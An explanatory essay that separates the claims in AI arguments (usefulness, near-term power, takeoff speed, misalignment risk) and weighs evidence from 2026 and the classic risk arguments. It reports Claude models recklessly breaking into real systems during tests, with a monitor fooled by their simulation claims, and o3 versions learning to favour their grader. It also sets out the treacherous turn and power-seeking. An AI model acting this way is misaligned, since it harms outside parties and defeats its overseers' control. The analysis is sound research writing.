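# Separating the claims in arguments about AI capability and risk

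## What separate claims do arguments about AI make?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as translating a contract, writing a program or proving a theorem. Since chatbots reached the general public in late 2022, people have argued about where the technology is heading, usually over several questions at once. Is AI any good today? How good will it get, and by when? Once it matches people, how quickly will it surpass them? Will it do what its makers and users want? A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others.

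Bundling means treating two or more separate claims as one, so that evidence for one seems to settle the others. Here is an invented specimen of the kind that turns up on opinion pages, with a label wherever a new claim enters:

> My accountant used to spend a week on my taxes, and with an AI model she now spends an afternoon (present usefulness). At this rate, AI will be able to do any office job by 2030 (near-term power), so hardly anyone will have one (diffusion). Soon AI systems will be designing their own successors, and within months they will be as far above us as we are above ants (takeoff speed). Nothing that intelligent will obey us (misalignment risk). Congress must ban the next generation of models before somebody builds it (action).

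Only the opening remark about the accountant reports something the columnist has seen. With "at this rate", the columnist extends an observation about tax returns to a forecast about all office work. The claim about ants doesn't follow from that forecast, since AI could match people in 2030 and then improve slowly. How clever an AI is and whether it obeys are also separate questions. A reader could believe every prediction in the paragraph and still oppose the ban.

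People also combine separate claims in reassuring arguments about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of premises and conclusions, records one that starts from "progress is narrow and gradual" and ends at "an AI catastrophe is neither imminent nor credible". It might follow from this premise that a catastrophe isn't imminent, but not that it isn't credible, because gradual progress can lead to the same outcome as fast progress.

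### The four claims

Present usefulness is the claim that today's AI systems do valuable work reliably enough to be worth using. One testable version is that, in a randomised trial held in 2026, accountants with an AI assistant will finish a standard set of tax returns at least 20% sooner than accountants without one, and make no more errors. "AI is a game changer" is a version that can't be tested.

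A trial is worth the trouble because users' impressions of a tool's usefulness are unreliable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes an experiment by the AI evaluator METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, but believed the tools had sped them up by 20%. Those tools are long out of date, but the result still shows that users can misjudge how a tool affects their speed. Usefulness also depends on the task. In a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using the model GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its range, but substantially worse work on tasks outside it.

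Near-term power is the claim that AI will, within a stated number of years, be able to do most of what skilled people do. Such AI is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people across most mental work, but sources define it very differently. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Other definitions in their list require AI to match the best professionals at virtually every mental task, or to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecasting site Metaculus set a much lower bar in a question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which used exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science as the test. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*,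 object that exam results don't even show whether AI will replace professional workers.

So "AGI is coming soon" is untestable because "AGI" sets no threshold and "soon" sets no date. A testable version would be that by 31 December 2030 there exists an AI system that can do at least 90% of the jobs people now do entirely on a computer, as well as the median worker in each and at no greater cost. Even with a date and a threshold, a prediction can't be scored if the speaker hedges. In *AI #195*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in November that AI capable of all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, and then added that it might not. That is candid, but no outcome could count against it. The speaker has to attach a probability to make such a statement scoreable.

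Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. Narayanan and Kapoor think the idea of superintelligence is incoherent as people usually conceive it. Most predictions of a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI that can do AI research builds a better AI, which then does the research better still. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates that such a loop will start in two to ten years. Doubters reply that hardware, data and missing theoretical insights would slow the loop, so it might take a decade or more to get from AI that fully automates research to superintelligence.

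The word "slow" causes much confusion in arguments about AI takeoff, and Sarma and colleagues set out two scales for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls decades or centuries slow, months or years moderate, and minutes to days fast. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI do what people intend, measures economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires about 19% growth a year (two to the power of one quarter is 1.19), while the world economy now grows at around 3%. Two people who both predict a slow takeoff may therefore expect very different rates of change. If a laboratory's AI improves itself in secret for a year, that year also counts on Bostrom's scale even though economic output has not yet changed.

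A precise fast-takeoff claim is that fewer than twelve months will pass between the first AI system that can do every part of an AI researcher's job and the first that outperforms the best human experts at every mental task. "Progress will explode" is a vague version of this claim. The precise version deliberately gives no start date, since someone could expect human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later, or human-level AI next year and then a long plateau.

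Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims its makers or users did not intend. A system "aims" at an outcome if it picks actions that lead there, as a chess program picks moves that lead to a win, whether or not it has an inner life. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* gives the example of an advanced AI whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue. It might earn the company money for a time, while gathering the influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. The owners wanted revenue within limits they never wrote down. Control over money, computers and people helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with quite different goals would all have reason to seek it. Nobody knows how to give a powerful AI one specific goal.

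Misalignment risk is the chance that misaligned AI causes serious harm, up to the loss of human control. Showing that a model has the wrong aims is only part of showing that it is dangerous, because it may be too weak to do damage, or people may watch it closely enough to stop it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this isn't especially hard.

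The most severe harm is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects of similar gravity, such as an irreversible seizure of power. The claim "AI could turn on us" is too vague to check. A more specific version would be that before 2040, an AI system acting against the instructions of both its developer and its user will cause at least 1,000 deaths. Forecasts of extinction are hard to test because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one.

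### Misuse, and what p(doom) leaves out

Misuse is harm that people do with AI on purpose. If a terrorist asks an AI model for help with a pathogen and the model helps, it has done what its user wanted, and a perfectly obedient AI would make this kind of harm easier. In a case of misalignment, the AI does harm that nobody asked for. Writers often mention the two together, as when *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* describes a scenario in which "a single misused or rogue AI" overpowers all its rivals. But the remedies differ, since screening customers and refusing dangerous requests works against misuse but does little about an AI whose own aims are wrong.

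A malfunction can cause harm without a malicious user or a system pursuing the wrong aim. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the tool missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs during development was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help detect a case before the doctor does.

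Many people sum up their fears about AI as p(doom), a single probability that it leads to catastrophe. They usually don't give a date or say whether "doom" includes misuse, or whether it means extinction or something milder. A single number also doesn't show how likely they think each step is, so two people can both answer 10% when one thinks superintelligence is unlikely ever to exist but almost certainly fatal if it does, and the other fully expects it and thinks it will probably turn out fine.

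A conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing assuming another is true, shows the difference. The chance that rain stops tomorrow's cricket match may be 5%, but 60% assuming tomorrow is wet. Similarly, if asked for the probability of catastrophe assuming superintelligence arrives by 2040, the two people who agreed on 10% will give very different answers.

### The two claims that slip in

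Diffusion is the spread of a capability into actual use, which can lag the capability by years. The columnist skipped this step in arguing that because machines will be able to do any office job, hardly anyone will have one. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but their use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, according to figures cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The essay's main precedent is electricity, whose gains hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. They came once factory owners had redesigned whole plants around the new power source. AI may not follow this precedent, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own installation.

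Forecasts need separate dates for when AI gains a capability and when people use it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Arguments about AI can also contain an unstated claim that somebody should act. That claim depends on a forecast and on a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable, for what benefit, and who should bear it. Still, disputes about policy are often disputes about facts. Christiano and the economist Tyler Cowen could share every value and still find each other's policies baffling, because their forecasts differ so much. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* compares Christiano's 2023 estimate of a 15% chance that by 2030 there is an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere (a swarm of solar panels around the sun) with Cowen's guess that AI will add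 a quarter to half a percentage point to annual American growth.

People who agree on the facts about AI can still disagree about what to do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI (2026) that an AI able to develop its own successor may come soon, and that only hubris or insanity could make the technology look free of risk. Clark also called building it one of the best ways for the species to advance itself. Many people would accept Clark's claims about timing and risk but conclude that the building should stop. People who disagree about the facts can also support the same policies. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI deeply wrong but allows that their policies may be correct.

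### Which combinations hold together

Some of the claims are linked. A takeoff requires human-level AI as its starting point, but not by any particular date. Misalignment can do harm only through a system with some ability, though that ability may fall well short of AGI. Beyond these links, one can often accept one claim and reject another without contradiction. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that even a single claim can be split into a view about where AI is heading and a view about how fast and how far it will go. Williams shares much of the sceptics' doubt about speed and scale, but thinks their best arguments don't undermine the view about direction.

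Everyone in the table accepts that AI is useful now.

| Position | Very powerful soon? | Fast takeoff? | Serious misalignment risk? | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful, not soon transformative | No; large effects take decades | No | No; people can keep control without breakthroughs | Narayanan and Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute) |
| Soon, fast and dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes | AI Futures Project |
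| Right direction, wrong speed | Later and more unevenly than enthusiasts expect | Doubtful | Open | Williams |
| Gradual takeoff, still dangerous | Either | No, on Bostrom's fast scale | Yes | Christiano in 2018 |
| Slow change at work, hard to control | Open | Open | Yes; control is not a solved problem | *AI is Not Normal Technology* |
| Powerful soon but controllable | Yes | Either | No | Illustrative; no named holder |

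Narayanan was still defending the position in the top row in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026). He and Kapoor also give a reason to think the row without a name is consistent. They base their case for slow economic change on barriers to diffusion and their case for safety on control, and they grant in their guide that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. A reader who accepts only the case based on control can expect very powerful AI within a few years without worrying about its safety.

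The same guide warns against picking too freely from *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* to form a middle position. The result may be inconsistent, because each has its own account of how technology changes society. That seems right about people's reasons for their claims, though the claims themselves remain logically separate. If regulation, habit and the slowness of real-world experiments would hold back a very capable AI in the economy, they should also hold back a rogue one to some extent. Anyone who relies on these constraints in one case but ignores them in the other needs to explain why.

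## What evidence bears on each claim, and how does each stand at the end of 2026?

If the columnist's accountant can finish the taxes in an afternoon, that is good evidence that AI is useful but almost no evidence that it will improve explosively or disobey anyone. An observation is evidence for a claim when it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The accountant would finish just as quickly whether AI was heading for a fast takeoff or a long plateau, so the example doesn't help distinguish between them. The same test applies to the evidence from 2026, most of which is more dramatic.

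### Present usefulness

The best evidence on usefulness comes from someone other than the user measuring how long real work takes, and how good the result is, with and without AI. The claim gains support if people finish sooner and their work is no worse, and loses support if checking and redoing the output uses up the time they saved. Users' own impressions are weak evidence. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers using AI felt faster but worked more slowly.

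AI tools no longer slow developers down in that way. METR (2026) reported in February, from newer data, that newer models speed software developers up. METR also concluded that its trial method has become unreliable. The trials need developers to do a random share of their tasks without AI, and those who gain most from the tools have the most reason to refuse, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

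OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for the company's coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs over many steps. On research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without human help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied even more by kind of work than by length. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the rise since March may not be due only to better agents.

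An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using if its mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose a job takes a researcher three hours by hand, and checking the agent's attempt takes fifteen minutes. With a 46% success rate, the researcher checks every attempt and redoes the job by hand in 54% of cases, which averages just under two hours. If the success rate is 25% and checking takes an hour, the average is three and a quarter hours, and the researcher would do better without the agent. Leaving aside the agent's own cost, it saves time whenever its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the job takes by hand.

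OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily. The median researcher's use in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the agents. Neither the usage figures nor the survey answers measure output, though. Researchers don't pay for their own use, and the survey answers are impressions of the kind that misled METR's programmers.

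*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, even though two of the models lead its index of AI capabilities. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can already replace those employees, but only weak evidence against the claim that it helps them. The claim that AI is already useful is well supported for software work and other tasks that are easy to check, and less certain elsewhere. Even if that claim were certain, the others would remain open, because a tool can be worth $2,400 a day without ever improving.

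### Near-term power

Support for the claim that AI will soon be powerful grows when AI completes longer and more varied work at a professional standard, especially work that can't be graded automatically. That support would weaken if progress stalled even as companies spent more, or if AI succeeded in only a few fields.

The most striking successes have been in mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a major conjecture about the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question in geometry. In September about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem after working for 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A month later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions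 or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

No model could have memorised these answers, because nobody had found them before. The results therefore rule out the sceptical claim that AI only repeats what people have already written. They also show that AI can outdo leading experts in at least one field of highly skilled intellectual work.

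But near-term power is a claim about most skilled work, and mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof. An AI system can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep one that works, whereas a hospital manager can't try thousands of ways of reorganising a hospital. Progress on 372 of 4,000 problems, about 9%, is impressive when the problems are open and failures do little harm, but a law firm couldn't stay in business if it won only 9% of its cases. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called solving them only a proxy for understanding, which they consider the real goal.

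Task length is a broader measure, though still one drawn mostly from software. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated these estimates for METR in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now have a horizon of about one working week, and that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about ten working weeks in late 2027 and two working years in late 2028.

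*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate, the horizon grows by that factor in a little over four months, so an error that large would shift forecast dates by only about that much.

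However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from three-minute to half-hour tasks far more easily than from half-hour to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold jumps. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiple of length. Part of the early growth in horizons was thus easier to achieve, but this objection applies less to recent growth, which has come on much longer tasks.

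A more serious problem is the gap between the test tasks and ordinary work. Models have a week-long horizon on tests, but OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of tasks that take two to four hours. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since METR chose its tasks for testing while OpenAI's researchers hand over whatever they need done. Real tasks often depend on unwritten context, and it may be unclear what counts as finished. Faisal reports the same weakness in METR's update, where no model met the required standard on work that calls for judgement. Together with Hong's result, this suggests that a week-long horizon on tests corresponds to a considerably shorter one on office work.

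The evidence for near-term power is therefore strong for work that a computer can mark and much weaker for work that needs a person's judgement. How soon AI can do most skilled work depends largely on whether, and how many years later, it makes similar progress on the second kind. These measurements don't cover what AI systems aim at, and they provide only slight evidence about takeoff. Progress on the measured tasks has sped up, with the horizon's doubling time roughly halving from about seven months in METR's original study of March 2025 to 3.6 months. But the trend alone can't show whether AI's help with research caused this, or whether the doubling time will keep shrinking, as it would if AI increasingly sped up its own development.

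### Takeoff speed

Nobody has observed a takeoff, because no AI yet matches people across most mental work. The best available indirect evidence is whether AI already speeds up AI research, and whether that speed-up is growing. A growing speed-up without a matching rise in staff or hardware would support a fast takeoff, while bottlenecks that AI couldn't relieve would count against one.

A small team from METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026, interviewing about fifteen staff and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its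 Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain it.

The main public measurement behind this estimate is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on that index since October 2025 as they did before. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models, and not at unreleased ones, could reasonably see a single jump rather than a lasting acceleration.

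Readers can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to avoid releasing information that could help its competitors. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, which gives those conclusions some credibility, but the public still has to trust METR.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress may imply a much larger effect on researchers' work. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Methods must then improve three times as fast, or somewhat less if they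 contributed more than half of the progress to begin with.

Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates about tenfold, with great uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

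Both halves of the argument are open to dispute. Thomas Kwa, who like Cotra works at METR, uses a model in which the parts of a job that don't involve coding can form a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, even instant coding can only double output. A tenfold gain would require AI to speed up nearly everything else researchers do.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of progress in methods is proportional to

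labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45.

With these exponents, doubling progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour (two to the power of 1/0.55). If computing power rises in step, doubling both is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the extra computing power is counted. That conclusion rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, not on published records of what it did, so it shows how uncertain METR's 80% is but doesn't replace it.

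Even if METR is right on every point, faster research is only partial evidence about takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after AI reaches human level. Everything METR measured came before that. Takeoff speed depends mainly on whether research keeps speeding up as AI improves, and a single measurement of a doubled pace can't show whether it will. At twice the old pace, what used to be a year's worth of progress takes six months. If each further year's worth took half as long as the one before, the intervals would be six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and the whole infinite series would take twelve months. But if the growing difficulty of new ideas exactly cancelled the help from better AI, every year's worth would still take six months, and ten years' worth would take five years.

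A speed-up can also come from a single improvement in method. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in several measures of AI capability that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

Some of METR's findings favour compounding. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, it found a substantial improvement on tasks with verifiable answers but thought the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Similarly, OpenAI's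 success rates show its agents completing a rising share of research tasks but still failing at most of the hardest kinds.

People who follow this evidence closely still disagree about what comes next. On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so fast in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil argued that it would take longer. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, meaning very fast progress driven by AI improving AI, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.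 Erdil's timeline may have shortened too, since Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had told Patel in a 2025 interview that they expected AGI to take another three decades, but AGI and full automation may not mean the same thing.

Erdil's 2040 is compatible with METR's estimate, but it requires a further belief. If the doubled pace lasted, the fourteen years to 2040 would bring as much progress as 28 years at the old rate. Someone who accepts the doubling and still expects 2040 must think that the speed-up will fade, that full automation is very far off, or that benchmark scores overstate progress towards it. The dispute about speed thus depends heavily on how much of human work resembles a benchmark, which is a separate question from takeoff.

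### Misalignment risk

METR assessed speed and danger separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Evidence on misalignment risk has to come from what AI systems do and how well people can correct or contain them. The claim is stronger if a system pursues its task in ways its makers would forbid, and stronger still if it hides this or defeats their safeguards. It is weaker if training reliably removes such behaviour in situations the training didn't cover.

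Four incidents during cybersecurity tests are the clearest recent case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes how Claude models broke into outsiders' real systems. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation.

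That judgement changed after Anthropic reran the most serious incident from various points, editing the evidence to make it plainer that the systems were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to reckless pursuit of a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The incidents resemble the earlier example of the revenue-maximising AI, because the instructions never specified which systems were off limits.

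The same investigation also produced opposing evidence. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and in some cases the models tried to stop. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. On a separate test, more alignment training (training a model to behave as its makers intend) reduced biased reasoning. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident as serious. Very few of those transcripts gave a model the chance to attack anything real, so the result can't be read as a rate of four in 481 million.

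The incidents are mixed evidence about control. Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four, and Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can control AI without first aligning it. But isolation is itself a form of control, and it failed because of an ordinary human mistake. Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too.

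One possible source of misalignment is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from successive stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it favoured. Later versions favoured what the grader would reward more than earlier ones did. Such a model may behave well while graders reward good behaviour, but differently when it detects no grader. The run included no safety training, so the experiment shows that training can push a model towards seeking reward, but not how strongly this affects the models that companies release.

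*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that good behaviour can spread too. When the team trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on a rather different test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did documents explaining how Claude should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits. The results are encouraging because they suggest that a model can learn something more general than a list of right answers. But a test score alone can't show that it has, because a model that has learned much less can get the same score.

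Current models have therefore shown misalignment, and training can reduce it. Whether misalignment will lead to a loss of human control is far less certain. The incidents were serious, but the models stayed within tasks that people had given them. No one has tested today's remedies on systems much more capable than their makers.

### Which findings bear on which claims

An empty cell in this table means the finding has little or no bearing on the claim. An asterisk marks the few findings that bear on more than one claim.

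| Finding | AI is useful now | Very powerful soon | Fast takeoff | Serious misalignment risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer AI tools speed up software developers | Supports | | | |
| OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, up from 23%* | Supports, unevenly by task | Supports a little | Supports a little | |
| No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees* | Counts weakly against | Counts against an early date | | |
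| AI solved famous open problems in mathematics | | Supports, for checkable work | | |
| The time horizon on software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, down from about seven* | | Supports, for checkable work | Supports a little | |
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before* | | Supports | Supports, if the gains compound | |
| Claude models broke into real systems during tests | | | | Supports |
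| Reinforcement learning made versions of o3 favour their grader | | | | Supports |
| Ethical training carried over to a different test | | | | Counts against |

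## Does the case for misalignment risk depend on a fast takeoff?

The people who first worried about misaligned AI expected a sudden takeoff, and they defined the danger to include both misalignment and speed. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an early Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's purpose as preventing a catastrophe "resulting from an intelligence explosion". A catastrophe that took thirty years wouldn't fit that description. On his website, Yudkowsky writes that the future may depend on "the goals of the first mind smart enough to self-improve". That phrase concerns speed as well as alignment, because being first matters much less if others can catch up.

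### The early argument, step by step

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared AI to nuclear fission. In 1933 splitting a handful of nuclei took hours or weeks of work, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of atomic power moonshine. But past a certain threshold, each split nucleus sets off more than one other and the reaction runs away. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might make a similar jump. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, developed the argument at book length. Its main steps are these, with a label for the kind of claim each one uses:

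1. An AI becomes able to improve itself and soon far exceeds human ability (speed).
2. Rival projects have no time to catch up, so one system gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to overpower everyone else (speed).
3. Intelligence doesn't bring good aims with it, and nobody knows how to give an AI the right ones (aims).
4. Resources and power help with almost any aim, so the system has a reason to take control (aims).
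5. The system hides its aims while people could still stop it, and acts on them once nobody can. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn (aims, with help from speed).
6. People discover the mistake too late to correct it (speed).

The fifth step requires progress to be somewhat fast, because a weaker AI would probably try the same trick first and do it badly. If progress were gradual, people would catch some of these attempts and learn what to look for.

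Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the central thesis of Bostrom's book as a claim about what happens by default if there is an intelligence explosion. The thesis includes no estimate of the danger without an explosion, though a review by Brundage quotes Bostrom as writing that a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". Showing that an explosion is unlikely would therefore weaken this argument, but it would not show that misaligned AI would be safe if it arrived slowly.

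A fast takeoff also doesn't imply misalignment. An AI could go from human level to superintelligence in a week and do exactly what its owners wanted. In Brundage's summary, the leading project could achieve its goals worldwide, whatever they were. If the owners wanted a dictatorship, the result would be terrible, but it would be misuse rather than misalignment.

### How writers took it apart

The economist Robin Hanson challenged the speed steps in a long online debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, later published as a book. Separating those steps from the claims about aims took longer. In 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo was struck by how varied people's reasons for working on AI safety were at a conference. He counted at least six arguments, and thought a person could believe any one of them without the others. The first involved rapid self-improvement. Another described gradual change, in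 which AI systems come to run the most important companies, firms that pause to align them lose out to firms that don't, and people eventually can't correct the systems' values. Two others, on misuse and on whether any human could safely hold absolute power, didn't require misaligned AI.

Ngo found this variety slightly worrying, because people who keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change may be looking for ways to justify what they already believe. But he pointed out that someone in the 1930s could have feared nuclear weapons for several unrelated reasons, and the overall worry would have been sound. He later decided that several of his six arguments were parts of a single argument.

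Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three parts of the argument in *Superintelligence* that depend on a sudden jump: the single system's decisive advantage, the failure of trial and error, and the treacherous turn. He then described newer arguments, from Paul Christiano and from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, that still involve misalignment but don't assume a sudden jump. These arguments were less detailed, and Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether the harm would amount to an existential catastrophe. Adamczewski wanted people to say which argument motivated them. For some, whether there would be a sudden jump was a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change their mind about the larger dispute, while others would have worried about AI anyway.

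Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the classic arguments in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, 2020). He answered readers' questions afterwards in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, where he accepted the third and fourth steps as usually stated but thought they were far from enough to establish a high risk. He questioned what critics call the discontinuity premise, that AI progress will speed up suddenly, enormously and in one place. He noted that Hanson and Yudkowsky had both expected much faster growth but had disagreed about whether it would take that form.

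Garfinkel still saw something in the underlying intuition that people can't stop AI systems from doing harm if the systems are more powerful than people and have different goals. That intuition doesn't depend on speed. But he thought the argument lacked a good reason to expect that people would fail to prevent such a difference in goals, and he wasn't sure anyone could supply a rigorous one. A sudden jump in capability had provided a simple reason, since nobody would have time to notice the problem, but anyone who argues without the jump needs a different one. Joseph Carlsmith later divided the argument into premises and assigned a probability to each.

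### Losing control gradually

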